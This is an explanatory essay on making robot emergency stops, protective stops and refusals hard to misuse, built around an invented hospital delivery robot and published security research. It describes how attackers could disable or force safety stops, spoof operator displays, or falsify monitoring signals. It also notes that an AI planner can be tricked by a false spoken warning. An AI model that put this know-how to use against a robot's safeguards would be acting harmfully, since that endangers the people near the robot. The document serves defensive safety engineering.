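# Designing robot stops and refusals that are hard to misuse

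## How robots stop, refuse and get stuck

Robots that work near people have safety responses: they stop, slow down or decline an instruction when something may be wrong. In an invented example, a hospital delivery robot belongs to a fleet of ten that carries medicines to the wards. It has wheels and one arm, weighs 80 kg and has a top speed of 1.5 m/s. While carrying an urgent dose, it receives a false warning of danger ahead and stops in the middle of a corridor, although nobody near it is at risk. A patient upstairs is waiting for the medicine, porters have to steer beds around the robot, and other robots may soon queue behind it.

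A false stop is a stop with no real hazard behind it, whether caused by accident, such as dust on a sensor, or by a deliberate trick. A nurse who finds a robot stopped can't see why. Someone may have pressed a button, a sensor may have reacted to a curtain, the robot's AI software may have refused to continue, or its rules may have left it with no permitted move. Each cause needs a different fix, and each gives a different person a way to stop the robot.

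### Emergency stops and protective stops

An emergency stop is a stop that a person triggers deliberately, usually with a button, to avert or reduce harm. The international standard, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action be enough to start it. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function of the machine, but it must not impair other protections, such as the release of trapped people. It is latched, meaning that it lasts until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not set the machine moving. On one of ABB's industrial robots, the operator resets the button and then presses a second one to switch the motors back on. ANSI, the American standards institute, also lists ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals as triggers, provided the pedals have no cover that would get in the way.

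ISO 13850 also specifies that the decision to press the emergency stop button must not "require the consideration of the resultant effects". Someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine should not have to think first about spoiled work or a blocked corridor. An early death shows what can happen when bystanders don't know how to stop a robot. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes how a robot arm crushed the maintenance worker Kenji Urada in 1981 after he climbed over a safety fence at a Japanese plant. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues did not know that and could only watch until someone managed to shut the robot down.

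The person pressing a stop need not think about its effects, so the designer has to. The same standard requires the stop to end hazardous movement "without creating additional hazards". This is often easy for a machine bolted to a factory floor, but harder for a robot that can come to rest across a fire door.

A protective stop is one that the robot's own safety system triggers, for example when a person comes too close. The OPC Foundation's *Terms*, a glossary for industrial communication software, takes its definition from the robot standard ISO 10218: an interruption for safeguarding purposes that keeps the programme logic, so that a restart is easy. If a laser scanner on the hospital robot detects a leg inside its protective zone, the robot halts but keeps its route in memory. Designers can let a robot resume automatically after a protective stop or require a manual reset, according to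 the *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms. A false protective stop therefore generally lasts until the person walks off or, if the robot needs a manual reset, until a member of staff arrives.

The two stops also differ in how reliable they have to be. Engineers grade safety functions by performance level, from a to e, with e the most reliable. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default grades in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as level c for the emergency stop and level d for the protective stop. The emergency stop's lower grade is consistent with ISO 13850, which treats it as a complement to other safeguards and never as a substitute for them. The emergency stop is there for dangers the other safeguards miss, while the protective stop has to work even when nobody has noticed the danger.

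### The three stop categories

The standard IEC 60204-1 classifies stops by what happens to motor power, rather than by who or what triggers them. It covers both single machines and groups of machines working together (IEC, 2016).

A category 0 stop removes power immediately. Universal Robots uses it when an arm exceeds a safety limit or the control system detects a fault, situations in which the software that would control a gentler stop may be unreliable. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes this as an "uncontrolled" stop, in which each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path.

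A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the robot brakes under control, then cuts the power once the robot has stopped. The emergency stop on a Universal Robots arm works this way, and the arm stays on its programmed path as it slows.

A category 2 stop also brakes under control, but the power stays on afterwards and the motors hold the robot in position. A typical case is an arm that stops because somebody has reached through a light curtain. Rainbow Robotics' manual page *stop category* describes how the arm then monitors its position and switches to a category 0 stop if it detects any movement. Because the power is still on, the arm can resume work as soon as the danger has gone, whereas it needs a restart after a category 0 or 1 stop.

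Manufacturers assign different stop categories to emergency and protective stops. Universal Robots uses category 1 for emergency stops and category 2 for protective stops. According to ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, presence sensors trigger protective stops of category 0 or 1, and the emergency stop is category 0 unless the customer configures it otherwise.

The stop category makes a large difference to how far a wheeled robot travels before it stops. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes a drive in a category 0 stop as one that coasts to rest, subject to whatever outside forces act on it. If the hospital robot is travelling at its top speed of 1.5 m/s and rolling resistance alone slows it by 0.2 m/s², it will travel about 5.6 m before stopping (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). Controlled braking at 1.5 m/s² would stop it in 0.75 m. Cutting the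 power therefore protects a person in front of this robot only if brakes close when the power goes. On a ramp, an unbraked robot might not stop at all, and a robot that balances on legs may fall when its power is cut.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

In a fail-safe design, a failure leads to a safe end state, where the remaining risk is acceptable (standards for road vehicles call this a minimal risk condition). The classic mechanism is a brake that a spring pushes shut and an electric current holds open. If the battery dies or a wire breaks, the current stops and the brake closes. Designers often apply the same principle to sensors, so that the robot stops when a signal is missing. This protects well against broken parts, but it also means that anything that interrupts the signal will halt the robot, whether or not a person is in the way.

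A fail-operational design keeps working after a failure, perhaps at a lower level. Aircraft flight controls must be fail-operational because an aircraft cannot halt in mid-air. Designers usually duplicate the computer, power supply or actuator so that a spare can take over, which adds expense and weight. Often the machine slows down or shuts off functions in steps, which engineers call graceful degradation. Slowing down can make it considerably safer. At 0.25 m/s the hospital robot would carry 2.5 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 90 joules at full speed.

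Duplication alone does not make a robot fail-operational. Universal Robots builds its arms with two independent safety channels that monitor each other, so that no single fault can disable a safety function. After a fault, the arm can still stop, but it does not continue its work.

Most mobile robots are fail-safe in this sense, on the assumption that a stationary machine is harmless. The OPC Foundation's glossary defines a safe state as one "free of hazards", which doesn't describe the halted hospital robot, because it is blocking a corridor and holding a medicine that somebody needs. A sensible design might combine the two approaches. The wheels would lock after a fault, but the drawer and radio would keep working on a separate power supply so that staff could find the robot and take the medicine out.

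### Where stops, refusals and deadlocks arise

A modern robot divides its work among several layers that run at very different speeds. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, describes a scheme in which models select actions, controllers turn those actions into commands, and actuators apply the commands to the body. Slow planning can run alongside fast correction as long as their outputs remain consistent. Safety engineers add a further layer that does not depend on the planner. For example, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, defines a limiting device in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* as one that stops all robot motion independently of the control program and the application programs.

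| Layer | Its work in the hospital robot | What can bring the robot to a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| AI planner | Interprets requests, chooses the route and the next action | A refusal, or a decision to wait |
| Motion controller | Turns the chosen action into wheel and joint commands many times a second | No feasible path, or an ordinary stop at the end of a task |
| Safety controller | Reads the emergency button and the scanners, checks speed and position limits | An emergency stop or a protective stop |
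| Brakes and motor power | Bring the wheels and arm to rest and hold them there | A loss of power, or a brake that closes by itself |

The safety controller handles emergency and protective stops, normally without information about what the robot is carrying or why. It compares a few signals with fixed limits and stops the robot if one is out of range. This simplicity makes it possible to test the controller thoroughly and certify it, but also means that it will stop an urgent delivery as readily as an empty run.

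A refusal is the robot's decision not to carry out an instruction, or not to continue one. It arises in the planner, because the robot has to interpret an instruction before it can decline it. If a visitor asks the hospital robot to open its medicine drawer, the planner can refuse while the robot keeps moving. The false warning in the corridor may have worked at this level too. If the planner treated the spoken warning as true and made the robot wait, the safety controller never registered a hazard, and a technician who looks only at that controller's records will find nothing wrong.

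A robot is in deadlock when its rules permit no action that makes progress, so it stays stuck though nothing is broken. A deadlock can arise from several layers together. For example, the safety controller might forbid forward movement while a person stands within a metre, the motion controller might block reversing without a clear view behind, and the planner might not permit abandoning a delivery halfway. Each rule is reasonable, but together they hold the robot in place when a visitor is in front of it and a linen trolley is behind it. Repairing or restarting any one component would not help. A deadlock can also outlast the event that began it, since a protective stop of two seconds may be long enough for the trolley to arrive.

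### Why protection also creates a means of disruption

A stop protects bystanders best when any of them can trigger it, because the person who sees a child's hand near the robot's arm may be a visitor with no staff badge or training. A distance scanner also can't distinguish a patient who has stumbled from someone who is deliberately blocking the robot. The central difficulty in designing such stops is that the openness that makes them useful also lets anyone within reach halt the service.

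Factories reduce the problem partly by controlling who is present. The 2025 edition of the standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics*, assumes workplaces that exclude the public and where the people present are working adults. It explicitly excludes healthcare robots and service robots that the public can reach. The draft standard for service robots, ISO 13482 (ISO's *Robotics*, 2024), is closer to covering settings such as hospital corridors. Its contents list includes robot stopping, restart interlocks, autonomous decisions and protection against unauthorised use. But the draft excludes medical devices and driverless industrial trucks, so the way a delivery robot is classified affects which rules apply and some of its maker's legal duties. The draft's scope is also "limited primarily to human safety", which leaves open how much weight a designer should give to the disruption when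 someone stops a service. By June 2026 ISO had moved the text to a final draft in the approval phase.

Protective strength and misuse resistance are separate aims. Protective strength is how reliably and quickly a mechanism prevents harm when a hazard is real. Misuse resistance is how hard it is to cause harm or disruption by triggering, blocking or exploiting a safety response. Misuse includes preventing a stop from working as well as causing nuisance stops.

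Protection against misuse conflicts with safety whenever it blocks or delays a stop that a real hazard requires. A badge reader on the emergency button would deter pranksters, but it would also prevent a visitor without a badge from using the button and break the rule that a single action must be enough. Delay is a less obvious problem. If the hospital robot waited half a second for another sensor to confirm that a person was present, it would travel another 0.75 m at full speed before it began to brake, doubling the stopping distance calculated above.

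Many improvements can reduce false stops or misuse without weakening protection. A sensor that tells steam from a person can reduce false stops without missing more people. Wiring that survives a single fault makes a stop both more dependable and harder to block. Under ISO 13850, each emergency stop normally covers the whole machine, but the standard allows smaller zones where stopping all linked machinery could create hazards or needlessly affect production. In a fleet of ten hospital robots, a button that halts only one robot still protects the person beside it, and the other nine can continue if they can get past. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 calls for a separate "normal stop" for uses such as the end of a shift, partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. A convenient normal stop gives people less reason to use the emergency stop, which remains as easy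 to press as before.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most concentrate on physical safety, while fewer address cybersecurity. Universal Robots notes that the new ISO 10218-1 requires a security assessment of the robot, with countermeasures where a cyber threat could create a safety risk. Cybersecurity is only part of misuse resistance, however. An assessment confined to unauthorised access would not cover a person who halts a robot by standing in front of it.

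## Listing what can stop the robot and who could gain from it

To make stops hard to misuse, a designer first needs to know what can trigger them. A table with one row per trigger is enough to start with. A first version for the hospital robot could look like this:

| What stops the robot | Who can cause it | What it costs them | Who the stop harms | Robots affected | Who can clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
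| Emergency button | Anyone within reach | One push, perhaps in view of others | The patient waiting for the medicine, people who need the corridor | One, plus any stuck behind it | Trained staff, at the robot |
| Scanner reacting to an object | Anyone who leaves a trolley in its view; also dust, steam or a curtain | Almost nothing | The same people | One, plus any stuck behind it | Whoever moves the object or cleans the scanner |
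| Person in the way | Patients, visitors, staff | Their own time, for as long as they stay | The same people | One, or several in a narrow corridor | The person, or staff who ask them to move |
| Spoken warning | Anyone within earshot, or a television | One sentence | The same people | Every robot within earshot | The robot after a check, or a supervisor |
| Lost network link | IT staff, a broken access point, someone interfering with the radio | Nothing by accident; equipment and some knowledge on purpose | Patients on several wards | Every robot in the area without a signal | IT staff |
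| Remote stop command | Supervisors, the maker's technicians, anyone who obtains their access or forges a radio signal | Seconds for an insider; for an outsider it varies widely | Patients on every ward the fleet serves | Up to ten | A supervisor, perhaps with a visit to each robot |
| Fire alarm signal | Anyone who can reach an alarm point; also burnt toast | One push and a risk of prosecution | The same patients, and people leaving the building if a robot blocks their way | Up to ten | Whoever resets the alarm |

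The fire alarm row has a real example in Aethon's TUG, a hospital delivery robot that communicates with lifts, fire alarms and automatic doors over Wi-Fi, according to *JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals* (Paganini, 2022).

The most urgent rows list stops that are easy to trigger and either have a wide effect or take a long time to recover from. Suppose one technician needs ten minutes to reach and reset each robot. Pressing the emergency button on one robot then takes it out of service for ten minutes. If a remote command latches ten robots in a stopped state, the first is back after 10 minutes and the last after 100, for a total of 550 minutes of lost robot time.

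It also helps to note beside each row who would gain from the stop. A thief might stop the robot to steal medicine from its drawer, while a porter in a hurry might stop it to use the lift.

Designers can't always remove a row from the list. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, a notice from the Swedish research institute RISE. The regulation does not allow autonomous mobile machinery with a remote supervisory function to operate while that function is inactive. A hospital robot that depends on such supervision would probably have to stop at some point after losing its network link.

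### Three directions of misuse

The table mainly covers the first direction, triggering a stop without cause. *Impact of security on safety*, by Karachristou and Clark, gives guidance on cobots, which are robot arms that share a workspace with people. It lists malicious triggering of emergency stops and other safety features among the ways to deny service. A person who stands in front of a robotaxi to trap its passenger also exploits a safety response.

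Someone could also prevent a needed stop, so the designer goes through the rows again and asks who could keep each trigger from working. Somebody might hang a coat over the emergency button or shrink the scanner's protective zone in the settings. Staff notice a false stop at once, but a robot with a disabled stop looks normal until someone needs to stop it.

The third is getting the robot into a position where stopping does harm. In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, Colledanchise (2021) imagines a household robot on its way home from a pharmacy. Thieves use cardboard boxes to steer it into an alley, where they steal it. The robot responds correctly to each obstacle, and the thieves exploit no flaw in its hardware or software. Colledanchise suggests a monitor that checks whether the robot reaches its destination within a set time.

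Each row also needs an entry for the worst place where that stop could happen, because even a justified stop can do harm there. In a hospital, for example, a robot might stop in a fire doorway or on the threshold of a lift because a person really has stepped in front of it.

### Why an analysis of random faults misses deliberate ones

In a hazard analysis, engineers start by listing the ways a machine could injure someone, then estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and add protection. They also consider foreseeable misuse, such as reaching over a guard, but usually only misuse by people who mean no harm. In security threat modelling, they start by working out who might attack the system, what those attackers want and what they can reach.

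The estimates in a hazard analysis often depend on faults being random. Suppose a scanner has two channels, and each is out of action one ten-thousandth of the time. If their faults are independent, both will be out together only one hundred-millionth of the time. The calculation no longer applies if a person can disable both channels by changing a setting they share.

Attackers can also choose when and where the robot stops. If the hospital robot spends 1% of its time in fire doorways, about one random stop in a hundred will happen there. But someone who wants to block a doorway can wait for the robot to enter it and then stop it, and can do so again the next day.

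Karachristou and Clark show how threat modelling works for a welding cobot. The analyst draws the system, sets its security requirements, and lists the people involved, the things worth protecting and the points of entry. The analyst then searches for threats under the six headings of STRIDE, a checklist from software security: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. After choosing countermeasures, the analyst checks whether they create new threats. For example, a camera that recognises authorised users is also a new point of entry.

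Listing who could gain from stopping the robot identifies attackers that a hazard analysis would leave out, but it gives less information about physical consequences. A reviewer who reads the entry "denial of service" can't tell whether a robot stood idle in its charging bay or a patient missed a dose.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is one way to join the two. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA looks for both failures and unsafe interactions between components that are working correctly. Analysts take each control action, such as "stop the wheels", and ask when it would be dangerous. The system might give the command when it shouldn't, omit it when someone needs it, give it too early or too late, or apply it for the wrong length of time. The first two cases match the first two directions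 of misuse, and a halt in a fire doorway is a case of bad timing.

William Young and Leveson extended the method to security under the name STPA-Sec. According to *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), they treated security as another property of the whole system that the same analysis could cover. For example, steam on the scanner, a visitor, or a supervisor with a grudge could all cause the unsafe action "the wheels stop in a fire doorway". Designers can reduce much of the risk from all three with a rule that the robot enters the doorway only when there is free space for it on the far side. They can write this rule without first estimating how many supervisors might stop the robot out of malice.

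STPA-Sec does not by itself show which problems to fix first. *UniSTPA* (2025) describes work by Liu and colleagues that combined a related method with STRIDE and a statistical model to quantify the risks of connected vehicles. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* mentions a method that detects conflicts between safety and security measures. Such a method should catch a proposal to put a badge reader on an emergency button.

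Teams can start from existing safety analyses. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024), for example, used STPA to examine the errors people could make when a robot hands medicine to a recovering patient. A security reviewer could go through such errors and ask which ones someone might make on purpose.

### Safety settings that software could change

In 2017 two groups of researchers showed that attackers could undermine the safety of industrial robots through software. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues tested a caged ABB arm. They took over its main computer through a network and made the operator's display show the motors off while they were on, so a worker who trusted the display could have walked up to a live robot.

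The emergency stop on that arm ran through a separate safety board. The board was mostly relays and fixed circuits, and users could not reprogram it. But the team pointed out that some makers had put emergency stops into software or onto wireless handsets. They argued that an attacker could force a stop on those robots or keep staff from triggering one. They did not demonstrate this on the ABB arm.

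*Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots*, by the security company IOActive, describes how an attacker could remotely change the safety settings of cobots from Universal Robots. SecurityWeek reported that the attack could also disable emergency functions. Universal Robots told Fortune (2017) that its products "undergo rigorous safety certification". This was weak reassurance, because Quarta and colleagues found that none of the industrial robot standards explicitly dealt with cyber threats at the time.

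Similar problems turned up later in mobile robots. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) lists 17 new vulnerabilities from two years of work on robots from Teradyne, which owns Universal Robots and the mobile robot maker MiR. In one, a safety controller still had its factory password. According to Rapid7's record, an altered program could disable the stop triggered by objects too close to the robot without affecting navigation. If this happened to the hospital robot, it would keep delivering medicines on time, and staff might learn of the change only when it failed to stop for someone. Less is known about humanoid robots. *Not an Accident* (2026) found that researchers had paid little attention to weaknesses in these robots' safety algorithms.

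Standards and laws now address part of the problem. The Machinery Regulation is broader than the 2025 industrial robot standard, whose security assessment would not cover the hospital robot. The Regulation requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. That evidence could show a hospital technician that somebody had shrunk a scanner's protective zone. EN 50742, a European standard with more detailed rules, had reached its final draft in 2026, according to IBF Solutions.

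Even with these rules, the robot needs a stop that works when its software is compromised. Quarta and colleagues noted that an operator who sees a robot misbehave can still halt it if the emergency stop is an electromechanical switch. They also recommended a hardwired switch for confirming critical changes, such as a change of operating mode. It helps to mark in the trigger table which stops would still work if an intruder controlled the main computer.

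### Where the table goes wrong

Someone filling in the remote command row carelessly might write that the culprits are outside hackers, that misuse takes expert knowledge, and that nobody is harmed. All three entries would mislead a reviewer.

Quarta and colleagues considered an insider the most likely attacker wherever an attack requires physical access. Karachristou and Clark call current employees the hardest type of attacker to account for, because they can reach the robot and understand it. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", but a team that works only from that phrase could easily forget its own staff.

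Insiders need not be malicious. Quarta and colleagues sent a survey to 50 robotics experts, and 20 replied. About 30% of them found the robots' default safety measures too limiting for some uses, and 60% had needed to customise them. The sample is small, but it suggests that the table should include people who only want to get their work done, especially for prevented stops.

The second mistake is to assume that attackers must be skilled. Pressing a button or moving a box takes no technical knowledge, and some network attacks take little. CISA's *Universal Robots Robot Controllers*, a 2018 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, rated the skill needed to exploit the flaws as "low". In 2022, CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* warned of flaws with low attack complexity in the server that controls TUG hospital robots. An intruder could have halted the service or taken full control of the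 robots, and could also have deleted user accounts, which might have kept a supervisor from logging in to clear the stop. CISA knew of no public exploit for these flaws, and Aethon fixed them and checked every site.

AI tools are reducing the skill needed to hack a robot. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), an AI system found 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robots, 16 of them critical. One lawnmower maker had used identical login details across its whole fleet, so anyone who extracted them from one machine had them for all. Makers can also leave known flaws unfixed. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, BobDaHacker says that Pudu spent weeks ignoring warnings that anyone could control its robots, some of which were in hospitals. By this account, Pudu replied within 48 hours once its customers had heard about the problem. The cost column therefore needs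 regular review.

The third mistake is to treat a stop as harmless because nobody was hit. Quarta and colleagues quote an executive at the robot maker FANUC, who put the potential loss from unplanned factory downtime at up to $20,000 a minute. That figure is of little use for hospitals, where the harm depends on what the robot is carrying. The table has to describe that harm precisely before anyone can weigh it against the protection a stop provides. "Delayed delivery" is too vague. If a dose must arrive within 15 minutes and each reset takes ten, the patient can probably tolerate one false stop but not two.

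## Choosing the state in which the robot comes to rest

Stopping a robot can itself be hazardous, so the designer has to plan the state in which it comes to rest. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on dependable robots, concludes that no single response is safe in every situation. Stopping immediately can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or touching someone. The end state also determines how much damage a false stop can do. If a robot always comes to rest in a harmless state, a prankster who triggers a stop causes little more than a delay.

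### Robots that cannot simply stop

A humanoid has to adjust its joints constantly to stay upright, so it falls if it loses power. An 80 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m releases about 630 joules, seven times the kinetic energy of the hospital robot at full speed. Its stop therefore has to be a controlled movement into a posture it can hold. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit 5 moves out of a person's way, stands still or lowers itself into a seated position, depending on what its sensors detect. In the company's video, it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, but anyone can make it kneel by walking up to it. Each false stop also delays the robot's work by the time it needs to get up again.

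An arm that holds a load over a person poses a different problem. Suppose it is moving a heavy screen across a hospital bed when the power fails. If the gripper needs power to grip, the screen falls on the patient. If the gripper and the brakes hold, the screen hangs over a patient who may be unable to move away. To end in a safe state, the arm has to keep moving for another second or two and set the screen on a table beside the bed. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for supervising robots after deployment, gives an example in which the load is a person, whom the robot is moving from a bed to a wheelchair. Halting halfway could cause the injury that the stop was meant to prevent.

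For a vehicle, the danger in stopping usually comes from where it stops. A driverless shuttle that halts in a smoke-filled tunnel keeps its passengers in the smoke, and one that halts on a level crossing may be hit by a train. At 5 m/s the shuttle would clear a 15 m crossing in three seconds, so driving on is often safer than braking. It is better still for the shuttle to wait before the crossing until there is room on the far side. The same rule keeps the hospital robot out of fire doorways.

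### A safe end state for each phase

Designers can work through these problems one task at a time, splitting each task into phases and starting a new phase wherever the best way to come to rest changes. For each phase, they write down a safe end state, the movement that leads to it and the longest time that movement can take. They then check that the robot can still make the movement after the fault that caused the stop, and that the end state will remain acceptable until someone arrives.

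The table below does this for the hospital robot as it hands medicine to a patient in bed. We assume that the arm reaches 0.6 m and retreats at 0.25 m/s, and that the wheels move the robot at the same speed.

| Phase | Safe end state | How the robot gets there | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to the bed | Parked by the wall, arm folded | Brakes, then creeps up to 2 m to the side if the way is clear | 9 s |
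| Taking the medicine from the drawer | Medicine in the locked drawer, arm folded | Puts the medicine back and closes the drawer | 6 s |
| Reaching towards the patient | Arm folded, medicine in the gripper | Halts, then retraces its path | 3 s |
| Patient and gripper both holding the medicine | Medicine with whichever has a firm hold, arm folded | Holds still for up to 3 s, opens the gripper only if the patient takes the weight, then retreats | 6 s |
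| Withdrawing the empty arm | Arm folded | Halts, then finishes the movement slowly | 3 s |

The handover is the hardest phase. Opening the gripper at once might drop a glass vial on the bed, and pulling the arm back at once might drag the patient's hand with it. Holding still for a moment gives the force sensor time to detect who is carrying the weight.

Six seconds hardly matters when the stop follows a lost network link, but it is far too long if the arm is pressing on the patient. The arm therefore has to give way to a push at every point of its retreat.

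In this design, the emergency button triggers an immediate latched stop of the wheels and the arm instead of starting any of these exits, so the halt must be tolerable in every phase. A spring can keep the gripper closed without power, and if the joints can be moved by hand, a nurse can push the arm aside to free a patient.

The table also shows which conditions to check before a phase begins. The robot should not reach over the bed unless its way back is clear, its battery is sufficient and its network link is working. If the link drops just before the robot reaches out, the arm is still folded and the stop only causes a delay. Someone who wanted to stop the robot in an awkward position would have only the few seconds of the handover to do it.

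### Predicting whether a humanoid can stop safely

The hospital robot has so few phases that an engineer can check each exit by hand. A walking humanoid passes through thousands of combinations of posture and speed, and a stop that works from one may fail from the next. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) presents PRISM, a method that trains a neural network to estimate the chance that a stop will succeed from the robot's current state.

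Pressing the stop on such a robot starts a fallback controller, a program that keeps the robot balanced and moves it into a fixed end state. In the experiments that was an upright stance with the arms in a preset position. The probability of a safe stop from a state x is

V(x) = Pr[ x(T) ∈ E for some T ≤ H, and x(t) ∈ S for all t from 0 to T | x(0) = x ]

Here x(t) is the robot's state t seconds after the trigger, E is the set of acceptable end states, and H is the time limit. S is the set of safe states, in which the robot has not fallen, hit anything it shouldn't or exceeded a joint limit. A stop fails if the robot knocks over a bystander before reaching an acceptable end state, or if it takes longer than H to reach one.

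A state counts as stoppable if V(x) ≥ α, where α is a threshold the designer chooses. With α = 0.95, at least 95% of stops from that state must succeed. V(x) depends on the fallback controller, so a better controller could make more states stoppable without any change to the robot's body.

Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for a machine with 29 joints, and testing failed stops on a real robot would wreck it. Sun and colleagues therefore recorded the robot's states during its normal work and loaded them into a simulator. They started the fallback controller from each sampled state and noted whether the stop succeeded. They then trained the network on these yes-or-no results to estimate a probability.

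The robot can stop easily from most states in normal work, and the network learns little from them. PRISM begins with three recorded runs and adds three more in each round. After each round, it finds where the network's errors are largest and takes more samples from those parts of the new runs. In simulation, this method used about 40% less data than even sampling and reached nearly the same accuracy.

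The test robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid that had to take an object from a cart, walk to another area and put the object down. Sun and colleagues trained the monitor on 33 runs and tested it on five others.

| Trial and sampling method | Labelled states used in training | Safe states classified correctly | Unsafe states classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PRISM | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
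| Simulation, even sampling | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Unitree G1, PRISM | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Unitree G1, even sampling | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

On the real robot's runs, the monitor thus missed 5.9% of the unsafe states and raised a false alarm in 30.0% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues consider this bias desirable because a broken robot is far worse than a false alarm. The labels came from replaying the recorded states in the simulator, so these rates measure agreement with simulated stops, not how often the G1 itself would have fallen or hit something.

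Most failures occurred while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Typically the robot was standing still, and an arm hit something while moving to its preset position. The fallback controller used the same end stance regardless of the surroundings. Pulling the hand out of the cart along the path it took in might have avoided many of these collisions. This is a good reason to choose end states by phase of the task, even on a robot with a learned monitor.

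The monitor's accuracy also depended on the floor's friction. When the simulated friction was higher than in training, accuracy on unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. Feet that would normally have slipped a little gripped instead, and the robot tipped over the edges of its feet. A monitor validated on polished concrete may therefore need new tests before the robot walks on rubber matting.

Anyone who reuses the threshold α should check whether raising it makes the monitor more or less cautious. By the definition, raising α should make the monitor more cautious, but in the reported threshold tests, accuracy on unsafe states fell from 99.4% to 81.5% as α rose from 0.47 to 0.57. The likely explanation is that the network's output in those tests was the probability of an unsafe stop. An engineer who didn't notice this could raise α to make a robot safer and make it less cautious instead.

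Sun and colleagues are too generous in arguing that detecting over 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, the second of four safety integrity levels for automatic protection. The 99% figure comes from simulation, at a setting where the monitor recognised only 62% of the safe states, and the result for the G1 was 94.1%. A safety integrity level also covers hardware failures and how engineers developed the software, neither of which a classification score measures.

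### Monitors that trigger stops

Sun and colleagues propose that the monitor should start a stop whenever its estimate falls below α. This works well if the estimate declines slowly, because a stop from just below a high threshold will still usually succeed. But when the robot reaches into a cart, the estimate might drop from 0.99 to 0.30 almost at once. The monitor would then start a stop that will probably fail, although the robot might have needed only another second to get its hand out. As future work, Sun and colleagues suggest a recovery movement that first brings the robot back to a stoppable state.

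False alarms are the other problem. If a tenth of the states in ordinary work are unsafe, then with the error rates from the G1, about three in four of the states the monitor flags would be safe. A robot that stopped at every flag would spend much of its day recovering from false stops.

The monitor also adds a row to the trigger table. Eide and Holt warn that falsified monitoring signals can force dangerous stops or hide a real problem. They call for redundant monitors that check one another and software that looks for anomalies in the monitoring data. Those measures would not help against someone who pushes a trolley close to the robot while it is reaching into a cart, because the resulting low estimate would be correct.

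It is safer to let the monitor influence what the robot does before a stop becomes necessary. A low estimate could make the robot slow down, postpone the next phase or prepare a different exit. The monitor should never block the emergency button, because even a stop that ends in a fall may be better than letting the robot continue.

### When someone withdraws permission

A robot may also have to stop because it no longer has permission to continue, for example when a supervisor cancels a delivery, a ward closes to visitors, or a patient decides not to take the medicine. In these cases, nothing is broken and nobody is in danger. Gill-Lakhowal (November 2026) argued in *Physical AI Safety* that this differs from a fault or a hazard and needs an exit that someone has approved in advance. A movement can be safe but unauthorised, and abandoning it halfway can create a new risk.

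Some factories already have suitable exits, such as those in PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, or the position a valve takes when it loses power. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking that these exits cover every action. Operators should also document how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors, who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had along the way.

Many designs don't make this distinction. In *NavGPT-3* (2026), a robot navigation system, the last filter before the motors issues the same stop command whether a protective stop is active or no permitted command remains. That may be adequate for a robot that only drives across open floors. If the hospital robot worked this way, cancelling the delivery during the handover would freeze the arm over the bed.

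Eide and Holt propose a graduated exit instead. The robot first switches to a restricted mode, with only as much speed and autonomy as it needs to finish safely. It continues the current action until it reaches a safe intermediate point, such as when a patient is supported or a load is on the ground. It then requests a handover to a qualified person and makes a controlled stop if nobody takes over in time. A collision or excessive force can still trigger an immediate stop at any stage. Eide and Holt have not tested the scheme, and they leave whoever deploys the robot to set the time allowed for each step.

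*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an operator closed a dumping site while a 30-tonne excavator was already on its way there with a full bucket. When the software checked permission only at the start, the excavator dumped up to 1.23 m³ of soil on the closed site. The team compared this with freezing the machine's target position and with a smooth stop, checked in advance by the software, that tilted the bucket back to keep the soil in.

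Freezing the excavator while it was swinging round was clearly worse than the checked stop. The swing motor ran at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds, and the machine swung back by up to 24.9° and took up to 6.3 seconds to settle. The checked stop settled within 2.1 seconds at about 74% of the nominal torque limit, but it needed room because the machine could turn another 33° before coming to rest.

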